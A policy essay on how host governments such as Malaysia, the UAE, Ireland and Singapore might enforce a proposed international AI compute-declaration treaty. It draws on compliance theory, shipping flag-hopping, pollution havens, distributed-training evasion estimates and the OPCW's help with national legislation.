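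Location could also become a real secret. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the 5-gigawatt campus as a network of smaller sites with underground facilities and air defenses. Satellite images may not reveal what is in an underground hall. Splitting the campus into 50 sites of 100 megawatts each would hardly strain the authority, since the staffing formula would add only about seven people. But the extra sites would make the government more reluctant to file a complete list.

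War would also make some of the MIRI draft's deadlines unworkable. A government expecting an attack would want to move its chips immediately, but the draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors might refuse to travel, or the host might say it couldn't guarantee their safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell a real danger from an excuse.

A treaty could allow the host to submit encrypted locations and reveal one only when inspectors select that site. It could also allow emergency moves if the operator reported them soon afterwards. Both changes would protect the host, but they would make it easier to hide a cluster, because inspectors could no longer compare the whole list with satellite images and power records in advance.

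### How fast the Gulf could build an authority

The first reason for optimism is money. Any hub could pay for the office itself, but Gulf governments could also match the salaries AI companies offer engineers.

Central control should help even more. State-backed bodies in the UAE plan electricity generation, transmission and much of the demand together, so the authority would not have to negotiate for each set of records. A ruler who wanted a register could order the grid company, customs and the main operators to supply the data within weeks. The MIRI draft's 120-day deadline looks more achievable in Abu Dhabi than in Dublin, where parliament would have to pass a law and companies could challenge it in court.

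The government's control over operators is also the best reason not to rely on the register. A ruler who can order a complete register can also order officials to leave a cluster out, and an official who objects has little protection. Hiring more engineers wouldn't change that, especially if they came on loan from G42. Ireland's data protection authority also faced doubts about its independence, but a European board could overrule its draft decisions. No Gulf regulator has a similar body above it for AI chips.

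The UAE's nuclear regulator is a partial counterexample. In 2009 the country created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation to oversee reactors that a state company was about to build at Barakah. Its first head, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US nuclear regulator. The authority licensed the first reactor in February 2020, about three years after it was originally due to start, so it at least did not approve the reactor before the operator was ready. But the operator had asked for more time, so the delay doesn't show that the authority could overrule a state company that wanted to go ahead. The UAE also had strong reasons to have a credible regulator, because it needed foreign reactor technology and had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

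Gulf states depend on American chips in a similar way, so a treaty could link chip supply to inspection. The treaty would not have to rely on the national authority for an independent judgment. The chemical weapons regime does not leave states to check themselves, and OPCW inspectors visit even the British government's own laboratory at Porton Down. In the same way, the treaty body could choose which Humain and G42 sites to visit and compare the declarations with Nvidia's delivery records. The national authority would then mainly collect declarations and arrange access, and money and central control are enough for that work.

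## Why a host government might under-enforce

A government can have the money, staff and legal powers to run a compute register and still choose to run it badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell it from a government that tries and fails, because both file late, leave clusters out and take months to answer questions. The treaty body needs to know which it is dealing with, because training and a draft law can help a government that can't comply, but one that doesn't want to comply could accept both and carry on as before.

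Malaysia's handling of AI chips fits either description. Johari, the trade minister, said in November 2026 that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He also couldn't see which law applied, and his ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) found this lack of customer details understandable, since operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

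Malaysia's enforcement problems so far look like weak capacity, but the scope of its planned disclosure law suggests that the government's priorities may also matter. The law would cover only chips under US export controls, which are the ones that could get Malaysia into trouble with Washington. A government that mainly wanted to know what was in its data centers would have little reason to exclude other chips, although it may also have chosen a narrow law because operators would accept it more easily.

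### Two explanations of broken treaties

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how often states break treaties on purpose. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) hold that states seldom do, and blame most breaches on unclear treaty language, weak capacity and the time social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty binds states but aims to change what private companies and people do. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulfur pollution it has to pass a law, write regulations and police power stations and drivers. A compute treaty would be more like the sulfur case.

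Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and requires its parties to report their consumption of certain chemicals each year. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied with the reporting requirement. An expert group found that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which couldn't comply without technical help. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally keep their promises. They say this can't be verified statistically but is a useful assumption for improving compliance.

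Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but think the record is misleading because governments mostly choose to sign treaties that require little change. They compare these governments to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating and so need heavier punishments.

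Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the main point is that deeper cuts need heavier punishment.

Both sides cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, so the protocol's early success is weak evidence that deep treaties work without punishment. Downs and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, which a shortage of officials cannot explain. The United States failed to detect most of the violations and did little about those it knew of.

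The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain, because those treaties required deep cuts but included little provision for punishment. They reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be true, but a treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

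The two theories predict different failures for a compute treaty. If Chayes and Chayes are right, many hosts would miss the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline despite acting in good faith. Their errors would affect large and small operators alike, and would shrink as the definitions became clearer and the authorities hired staff.

If Downs and colleagues are right, a treaty that required only declarations might work well from the start, because it would require little change from states. Its success would be poor evidence that a treaty that also limited training, as the MIRI draft does, would work. Under the stricter treaty, the clusters missing from a host's declarations would tend to belong to the investors it most wanted to keep, and Singapore, despite its capable administration, might leave out as many as a weaker state. The treaty body could test whether such omissions were deliberate by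 offering help and seeing whether the host then declared the missing clusters.

### The host's calculation

A government deciding whether to enforce the treaty strictly has five things to weigh up. Lax enforcement pays when:

d × b + c > q × L

- b is the yearly benefit of the investment.
- d is the chance that strict enforcement drives the investment away.
- c is the yearly cost of enforcing.
- q is the chance of being caught in a year.
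- L is the loss if caught.

Suppose, as an illustration, that b is $500 million, d is 2%, c is $4 million and L is $1 billion. Lax enforcement then saves the government $10 million in expected investment losses (b × d) and $4 million in costs (c), or $14 million in total. The government breaks even if it has a 1.4% chance of being caught, since its expected loss is then also $14 million. It would therefore comply at a 10% chance, where the expected loss is $100 million, but not at a 1% chance, where the expected loss is $10 million.

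The break-even point moves a good deal with d and L:

| Chance that enforcement drives the investment away (d) | Saving from lax enforcement | Break-even q if L is $1 billion | Break-even q if L is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $6.5 million | 0.65% | 3.25% |
| 2% | $14 million | 1.4% | 7% |
| 20% | $104 million | 10.4% | 52% |

By this calculation, which theory is likely to hold depends on d. If d is 0.5%, the cost of enforcement is more than half of what the government saves by being lax, so outside help with that cost could change its decision. If d is 20%, the cost of enforcement hardly matters, and the treaty body would have to raise the penalty or the chance of being caught instead.

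The formula counts only one year of lost benefit, but a company that leaves may stay away for ten. In that case, with d still at 2%, the expected loss of investment rises to $100 million. Adding the $4 million cost makes lax enforcement slightly better for the government even with a 10% chance of being caught. The formula also leaves out motives to comply. A government may comply because it takes its legal obligations seriously or wants other states to trust it, and Chayes and Chayes would expect both motives to matter.

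The formula also assumes that other states punish every violation they find. A government could reduce the risk of punishment by keeping its authority understaffed. If inspectors then found an undeclared cluster, the government could blame a lack of engineers and might get training instead of a penalty.

### What a hub gains from data centers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The yearly benefit to Malaysia is much smaller, because most of the equipment is imported. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), estimates that only about 30% of the value added from capital spending stays in the country, mostly in construction.

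About 70% of a data center's operating spending is domestic, mainly rent and utilities. AMRO's finding that domestic value added is limited therefore applies to the construction stage. At 70%, operators would have to spend about $714 million a year to produce the $500 million benefit in the example. The $500 million would still overstate what the country stood to lose, because other businesses could use some of the same land, electricity and engineers.

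Data centers provide few permanent jobs. AMRO puts the usual number at 30 to 50 per site once it opens. Johor's 12 sites in 2024 had an average capacity of about 33 megawatts, which implies roughly 0.9 to 1.5 jobs per megawatt. At those rates, the 1,110 megawatts now operating in Johor would support about 1,000 to 1,700 permanent jobs in a state of four million people. This estimate leaves out construction workers and outside contractors, and large sites may need fewer people per megawatt.

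The government seems to agree that the jobs are few. Human Resources Minister R Ramanan told parliament in October 2026 that job numbers were not proportional to the investment announced, but he gave no total, according to Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026). The OECD had reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to Malay Mail's *OECD says Malaysia’s data centre boom brings growth but few jobs* (2026).

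Tax breaks reduce the public revenue at stake. Under Malaysia's Digital Ecosystem Acceleration scheme, a new digital infrastructure company can choose between a tax rate of 10% or 15% and an allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending, depending on the conditions it meets. At the standard corporate tax rate of 24%, the 100% allowance on $1 billion of spending could save the company up to $240 million. Malaysia began replacing older incentives with a New Incentive Framework in March 2026, according to The Star's *Digital tax incentives* (2026). The investment agency's article *From scale to purpose* promotes both the scheme and the framework to data center investors.

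Ireland relies more on a low general tax rate, 12.5% on trading profits and an effective 15% for large multinational groups. This could make b larger there than the data centers alone would suggest. A few American companies pay much of Ireland's corporation tax, and a government that feared upsetting them over a chip register would be worried about losing that revenue as well as the data centers.

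It is unclear whether Malaysia's treasury gains or loses money on data centres. In Links' *Malaysia’s data centre boom*, an official of the opposition Socialist Party asks the government to publish its net gain after incentives and infrastructure costs. The government hasn't done so, as far as public reporting shows.

Ministers may still value the investment more than an economist would. The same article reports that data center and cloud projects made up almost 44% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026, so losing them would be very visible. Public bodies also have their own reasons to keep the tenants, because Tenaga sells them power and a state-owned developer sells some of the land.

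Local politics works against under-enforcement. Residents near one Johor complex held Malaysia's first protests against a data center, and Selangor, the country's richest state, now requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Selangor's requirement, like Johor's refusals of some projects, suggests that officials are willing to upset some investors.

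### What a hub could lose

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing other countries could withhold from a hub. Without new chips, existing data halls would keep running but gradually become obsolete, and the hub would stop growing. AMRO expects Malaysia's capacity to rise from at most 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to 3 or 4 gigawatts by 2029. If the yearly benefit rose in proportion from $500 million, it would reach at least $1.5 billion. A ban that prevented this growth would then cost at least $1 billion a year by 2029, so an L of $1 billion looks too low for Malaysia. The loss might be smaller for Ireland, where the grid already limits growth.

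The US government has begun making such threats. Besides imposing the licence requirement in its November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

Investors took the licence requirement seriously, at least at first. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company with a data center business, fell by as much as 19% during trading the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, however, expected delays to some projects but no fundamental change in demand. A full ban on new chips would presumably do much more damage than a licence requirement.

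These threats concern Chinese access to American technology, so they wouldn't make a host enforce a compute treaty in general. A government that left an American company's cluster off its register would probably have nothing to fear from them. To deter this, the treaty would have to make chip supplies depend on accurate declarations. The supplier countries would also have to carry out the threat, which would cost their own companies sales. If the hub expected them to back down half the time, L would effectively be half as large.

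### Whether declaring would drive investors away

Filing a declaration is cheap. The 2,000 H100s outside Dublin would have cost about $62 million at 2025 prices. If the company spent 100 hours on each quarterly return, at $100 an hour, it would pay $40,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the price of the chips. A limit on training would be far more serious, because a company that wanted to train a very large model could no longer use the cluster for its main purpose. For a treaty that required only declarations, d might therefore be well below 2%. If d were 0.5%, the government in the example would comply even if its chance of being caught were only 1%.

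Operators might reply that declarations are the first step towards limits, and they can cite precedents. Chayes and Chayes write that treaties commonly begin with weak duties and add stronger ones. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research and information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. A 1979 convention on air pollution also began with general cooperation and gained limits on sulfur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

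The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample. Ordinary chemical plants have declared large-scale production under it since 1997, and it has never capped their output. But those declarations help inspectors check that plants aren't making weapons, and nobody proposed them as a step towards making fewer chemicals. The compute proposals are closer to the ozone case, since Miotti and the MIRI draft both combine declarations with limits on training. Operators would have good reason to expect limits, though that alone doesn't mean they would leave a particular host.

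Some Chinese tenants would have a more immediate reason to leave, because under the MIRI draft the host would send details of the clusters they rent to the US government. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). For a hub that depends heavily on these customers, as Malaysia seems to, d could be closer to 20%, and the host in the example would gain from lax enforcement even with a 10% chance of being caught. However, the new US licence rule may already be driving some of these customers away, in which case a treaty would have less additional effect.

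## Whether operators would move to avoid declaring

A host that is unsure whether to enforce mostly worries about losing investment to a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that attracts business with laxer rules or enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes two ways this could happen with compute. Cloud companies and AI developers could relocate, or developers could stay where they are and run their workloads in a laxer country.

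### The haven argument in four steps

For havens to defeat a declaration regime, four things have to be true:

1. The rules differ between possible hosts.
2. Operators notice the difference and care about it.
3. Moving costs them less than complying.
4. The destination stays lax after they arrive.

Rules on AI in general already differ a lot between jurisdictions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no shared model even within Asia, where South Korea has a framework law while Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary tools. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills, while places with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary approaches. The paper leaves open whether having a developed AI industry makes governments more lenient. A compute treaty would give all its members the same formal duty,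 so the differences that mattered would be between members and non-members, and between members that enforce the duty and members that don't.

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the case for sacrificing safety rules for speed. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a similar prediction by Konstantinos Komaitis that burdensome British rules would lead online platforms to move their servers abroad. Such warnings are weak evidence of what a company would do, because they are easy to make and may get the rules softened. Shipping and manufacturing provide better evidence, because owners in those industries have had the choice of moving for decades.

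### Ships that change flags

Every merchant ship has to register with a flag state, which is responsible for ensuring it meets international standards. Open registries, also called flags of convenience, accept ships with foreign owners. Around three-quarters of the world fleet now uses them, according to *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* (Lloyd's List).

*Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*, by Luo, Fan and Li, uses registration records for 48,477 ships to study why operators choose foreign flags, as 54% of them had. Among operators from countries without open registries, a ship was more likely to leave its national flag if port officials inspected that flag's ships often, and less likely to leave if the home country enforced international rules loosely. Both results fit the haven argument. But these operators were also more likely to leave a flag that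 lost many ships, and tended to register their better ships abroad. Luo and colleagues conclude that these operators wanted lower costs and more flexibility, not lower safety standards. Operators from open-registry countries instead tended to register their worse ships abroad.

Other countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among port authorities, places each flag on a white, grey or black list based on how many of its ships inspectors detained over three years. In 2020 it had 41 flags on the white list, 16 on the grey and 13 on the black, according to Hansa (2020). German officers alone carry out about 1,000 to 1,300 inspections a year. They find deficiencies on about half the ships and detain about 4%, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*.

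The lists matter because port authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States target flags with bad records, as the *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) explains. So a careful owner under a bad flag faces delays because of other owners' ships and has a reason to leave. That gives the registry a reason to improve or to expel its worst ships.

Inspections seem to improve individual ships. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection, across 874 repeat inspections. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because a ship inspected at its worst tends to look better later.

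DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* finds a race to the middle among the registries themselves. Pressure from ports, unions and international organizations made open registries raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries. The data in Luo and colleagues partly support this. On an earlier edition of the performance table, open registries averaged slightly fewer bad marks than other flags (2.56 compared with 2.96), but they lost ships at a higher rate (0.135% compared with 0.087%).

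*Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag. Recently, some large registries have removed tankers that carry sanctioned oil, and smaller ones have registered them. Gabon's registry grew this way and by 2024 was the fastest-growing in the world. A published ranking of compute hosts would probably have a similar effect. It would put pressure on hosts that want ordinary customers, but a few others could make money from customers that other hosts reject.

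Port states also have leverage that a compute treaty would lack, because ships must keep calling at ports to earn money. The US Federal Maritime Commission, which began investigating open registries in May 2025, can charge a ship up to $1 million per voyage, according to Global Financial Integrity. A chip, however, passes through customs once and can then run for years, so a supplier country can punish a lax host only by withholding future shipments.

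### Factories that face stricter rules

Moving a factory is more like moving a data center, because both require building a new facility. Economists have disagreed about the size of the "pollution haven effect", in which strict environmental rules push dirty production abroad.

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2018) found one of the larger effects. It used the carbon dioxide emissions that 1,970 large companies reported by country from 2008 to 2015. Where the home country's policies were one standard deviation stricter, companies emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad, but still about 14% less worldwide. These figures are consistent if companies produced roughly four-fifths of their emissions at home. In that case, up to two-fifths of the domestic reduction reappeared in other countries. That is a substantial leak, but more than half of the domestic reduction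 was still a net reduction worldwide.

OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* found a much smaller effect among 3,364 listed manufacturers from 24 countries between 1995 and 2008. When energy at home became 1% more expensive relative to China, companies held about 0.5% more foreign assets. A carbon tax of $55 a tonne would raise energy prices by about 20% but add only 2.6 percentage points to the share of assets held abroad, which averaged 27%. All these companies already had assets abroad, so moving should have been easier for them than for most. *Pollution Havens and Foreign Direct Investment*, which covers investment projects in 24 formerly communist economies, also describes its evidence for pollution havens as relatively weak. A research review published by CEPR found no relocation large enough to warrant concern.

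The studies may disagree partly because the OECD measured assets while Ben-David and colleagues measured emissions. A company can move polluting work to a plant it already owns abroad without buying many new assets. If this explains the difference, compute workloads should move more readily than data centers.

Ben-David and colleagues also found that tighter rules at home pushed emissions abroad, but looser rules in a foreign country did not attract them when home rules stayed the same. A hub that weakened its enforcement to win business might therefore gain very little. The danger is that the treaty would lead many hosts to tighten their rules at once, which would push operators towards any country that had stayed outside it.

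If operators moved to avoid declaring, the neighbors of strict countries would probably gain the most. Feddersen (2013), in *Pollution Havens*, used industry data from 49 countries and found that manufacturing output was higher where firms had good access to markets with strict environmental policy. Companies likewise built in Johor when Singapore stopped approving data centers, though refusing new data centers is far harsher than requiring operators to declare what is in them. Feddersen suggests that regional agreements could prevent most of the leakage that a global agreement would prevent, which is a good reason to bring Singapore and Malaysia into a compute treaty together.

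### Moving, building elsewhere or renting

A ship can change flag through paperwork while it is at sea, but a cluster needs a hall, a large power supply, cooling and staff, and a new site can take years to build. An operator has three ways to leave a host state, and their costs differ greatly.

**Moving an existing cluster** looks irrational if the only aim is to avoid declaring. The 2,000 H100s outside Dublin cost about $62 million. If they have a useful life of four years, two months out of use would waste about $2.6 million, which is 65 times the estimated $40,000 annual cost of filing returns. The operator would also have to pay for transport and a new hall, and might still owe rent on the old one. Under the MIRI draft, it would also need approval to move the chips, so it couldn't leave unnoticed.

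Building the next cluster elsewhere is much cheaper than moving an existing one, so the risk of losing operators is greatest for a hub that is still growing. In Johor, most of the capacity on the consultancies' lists is not yet operating, so many operators could still change their plans. But they choose sites for power, land, taxes and access to chips. Filing a quarterly return costs very little compared with any of these, though a limit on training could change their choice.

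**Renting capacity abroad through a subsidiary** takes the least time and money. The reported arrangement between Alibaba and Speedmatrix in Johor suggests that companies already do this to get around export controls. Shipping provides a legal precedent. Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* shows that firms put individual ships into separate subsidiaries and increasingly split legal from ultimate ownership, which protected the parent company from liability.

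If a developer rented chips in a treaty member, the operator would still have to declare the cluster, but the declaration would not show who was using the chips unless it also named the customer and the customer's parent company. To keep the chips off the register as well, the developer would have to rent in a country that had not joined the treaty or did not enforce it.

| Escape | Likely if hosts only require declarations? | Likely if the treaty also limits training? |
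|---|---|---|
| Moving an existing cluster | Very unlikely | Unlikely, except for a very valuable cluster |
| Building the next one elsewhere | Unlikely | Plausible, if power and chips are available |
| Renting abroad | Plausible for users with something to hide | Likely |

Operators have a limited choice of countries in which to rent compute. A 2024 count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and 30 of those countries offered GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of the GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The count covers only public clouds and is dated, so it probably misses some newer companies that rent out AI chips.

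Moving also doesn't help if the duty to declare applies to a company wherever its data centers are. Most cloud providers are in the United States and subject to its rules, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out. An American operator that left Ireland for a non-member could still have to declare to the US government. The EU's AI Act can apply to a provider in another country if people in the EU are meant to use the system's output, partly to stop companies avoiding the law by relocating. A treaty could cover companies on both grounds, where they are based and where their systems' output is meant to be used.

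Whether a haven can stay lax depends on whether exporting countries keep supplying it with new chips. The argument that operators would move to a haven is therefore weakest for companies that need the latest American hardware and strongest for those that can manage with older, smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

### Splitting a cluster instead of moving it

An operator may be able to avoid declaring without leaving the country. If the treaty exempts small clusters, a company can spread its chips over many exempt sites and train one model across all of them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip training run divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way money launderers split a payment so that no bank reports it. A developer could do the same with rented machines by dividing a run among several cloud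 companies.

Developers usually put their chips in one building because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Newer methods let each of several sites train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. These methods need far less communication, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Rahman estimated what this would cost an evader who kept every site within the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman works at MIRI, so the paper tests the institute's own proposal. The estimates allow about two years for each run.

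| Size of run | Law or proposal that uses this limit | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion |

The lowest figure is the least surprising, since a single cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The middle figure is more worrying for a treaty. At that scale, distributed training costs about three times as much as ordinary training, which a determined evader could afford. The evader would need only a few dozen small sites, which wouldn't show up in a grid company's records and wouldn't have to be in a hub. Strict enforcement in Johor or Dublin would therefore do little to prevent them.

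At the top of the range, evasion looks much harder. The evader would need thousands of sites, and the resulting model would only be about as good as one from a centralized run a fifth of the size. The estimates are also less certain there. The experiments behind the main efficiency figures used at most 16 sites, and Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's limit. Rahman considers the general finding robust but expects the precise figures to be unreliable above 10²⁶ FLOP.

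Rahman recommends four countermeasures:

- a registry of chips, with technology that lets each chip prove where it is;
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers, because an operation with many sites needs many staff;
- a memory limit, so that a cluster counts as covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory;
- challenge inspections, coordinated across all the suspected sites.

The memory limit would be the easiest for a host to adopt, because it only changes a definition. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of an illegal 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The location technology would be much more powerful but would miss the many chips already in use that can't be upgraded to support it. Whistleblower programs should work well against companies but poorly against governments.

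Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic because evaders could easily disguise the small amount of data involved. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives internet providers a slightly better chance of spotting suspicious patterns, but says competent adversaries might still evade detection. It also discusses lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

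*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller the most skeptical position, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. This view seems too strong while the best training hardware is a narrow class of expensive chips, which a registry could track from the factory. It would be more convincing if developers could train dangerous models on older or more ordinary machines.

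### Why some operators might prefer a trusted host

Operators might also choose a host because other governments trust its declarations. A company that spends billions on a site needs to know that it will keep receiving chips, and a host with a reputation for tolerating evasion could lose access to them.

Shipping offers some evidence that strict registries can attract business, although lax ones have attracted more. Luo and colleagues class Singapore and Hong Kong as registries that offer much of the flexibility of an open register but demand high-quality ships. Each had about 1,000 foreign ships in the study's data, which put both among the ten most popular open registries. Panama, which they describe as accepting virtually any ship, had almost 7,500.

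Data center operators have accepted demanding conditions, such as Ireland's grid rules and, for G42, needing American approval to keep its favorable chip terms. Singapore's government turns away some investment, and Malaysia's has asked Washington who is buying chips. None of this shows that an operator would choose a country because it has a compute register.

Operators' preferences would also depend on their customers, since Chinese tenants have more to fear than American ones from a register that the US government can read. Hubs might therefore specialize, as ship registries have, with trusted hubs serving companies that need new American hardware and the others serving companies that can't get it legally. But US chip rules target Chinese access, not inaccurate registers, so a trusted declaration would be worth little to an operator until exporting countries took it into account in licensing.

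## How the OPCW helps states write and apply their laws

A host government that wants other countries to trust its declarations needs a law requiring operators to file them. The OPCW has helped governments write such laws for chemical weapons for almost three decades, and every year it counts the countries that have them. Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia and the largest Gulf hubs all have the basic set of these laws. Sixty-three other countries still don't, although nearly all of them have a draft.

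### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to ban the people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention bans the state from doing. The state must back the ban with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. It must also name a national authority, tell the OPCW what legal measures it has taken and help other parties with theirs. Each country does this under its own constitution, so some have a separate chemical weapons act and others rely partly on a general penal code.

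The duty applies even to a country with no chemical industry, because a terrorist group could buy or make chemicals there. In a note on capacity building, the OPCW (2026) cites a decision by its Executive Council that links help with national laws to prosecuting such groups.

In 2013 the parties replaced criteria they considered obsolete with seven initial measures, the minimum for a state that has neither chemical weapons nor a plant it must declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows how many of the 193 parties had reported each measure in full by July 2025.

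| Initial measure | What it does | Parties reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Gives terms such as "toxic chemical" the convention's meaning | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
| Control regime | Controls listed chemicals and makes traders report imports and exports | 133 to 136, depending on the list |
| Prohibitions | Bans people and companies from making or using chemical weapons | 153 |
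| Penalties | Punishes those who break the ban | 150 |
| Reach abroad | Applies the criminal law to citizens in other countries | 132 |
| Power to make regulations | Lets ministries fill in the details later | 142 |
| National authority | Gives the OPCW an office to deal with | 192 |

Naming an office is evidently easy, since only Somalia has yet to do it. Governments also find it fairly easy to ban a weapon that almost nobody wants to defend. They lag on the trade reports, where sixty parties have not reported complete rules for at least one of the three lists of chemicals. Of the seven, these reports are the closest to a compute declaration because they make ordinary companies send routine information to the state.

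### The help, from first draft to parliament

A government without a law can start from model legislation and adapt it to its own legal system. It can also start with a gap analysis, in which a lawyer lists the treaty's requirements, looks for a national provision that meets each one and marks those that have none. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) recommend both in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Three of the four work at VERTIC, a London charity that helps governments draft laws for arms control treaties. Governments therefore don't have to rely on the OPCW's lawyers alone.

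Walsh and colleagues call tailored, sustained assistance one of the most effective ways to speed up progress. They may be right, but they provide such assistance and ask governments to help fund it. Their statement also includes no figures on how many of the laws VERTIC worked on have passed.

Once a state has a draft, the OPCW's lawyers compare each provision with the convention and suggest changes. In the year to July 2025, they did this for texts from six states and answered questions from two states about their drafts. Some governments then attend a review forum, where their officials and the OPCW's lawyers go through the comments and agree on the next steps. The OPCW held forums for two countries that year, Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe.

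The later stages are closer to lobbying than to legal drafting. In April 2025 the OPCW brought together officials from 23 African states without complete laws. They role-played answering colleagues who see no need for a chemical weapons act. In July the OPCW hosted a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, at its headquarters to discuss the country's bill, and the delegation committed to a plan for passing it. The OPCW organizes these visits for countries close to adopting a law, and this was only the seventh.

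Help can continue after a law has passed. The OPCW's mentoring program pairs an experienced national authority with one that needs support, and the two visit each other's offices to discuss how to run a national authority, handle inspections and track chemical shipments. India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala exchanged visits in 2024–25.

Outside donors have supported some of this work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015) backed mentoring, assessments of national authorities and a legal workshop for Caribbean and Central American states. Ten years later, 15 of the 33 parties in Latin America and the Caribbean still lacked some of the initial measures. Nobody knows how many would have lacked them without the workshop, so this figure doesn't show that it failed.

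The whole operation is small, which suits a compute treaty with few hubs. At six reviews a year, the OPCW's lawyers would need about eight months to read draft laws from Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE, but the MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for the register. The model law would therefore have to be ready before the treaty came into force, preferably as an annex to it, so that governments could put both to their parliaments together.

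### The record

Governments had more than four years to prepare for the chemical convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. But only 59 parties had reported their legal measures to the OPCW by the end of 2001. In October 2003 the parties adopted an action plan that asked each government for the full text of its laws and aimed for all of them to pass the necessary legislation by November 2005. They adopted further decisions on national laws in 2004, 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009, so the work continued after the target date.

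The seven measures allow a consistent comparison from 2013, when 107 of 189 parties (57%) had all of them. By July 2025, 130 of 193 (67%) did, another 36 had some, and 27 had reported no legislation. The number with all seven rose by 23 in 12 years. If it kept rising at that rate, the last country would have all seven in about 2058.

A newer count should exist by now, but no 2026 edition of the overview appears to be public. The OPCW's council discussed the 2025 figures in October 2025 and met again in October 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of the organization's papers.

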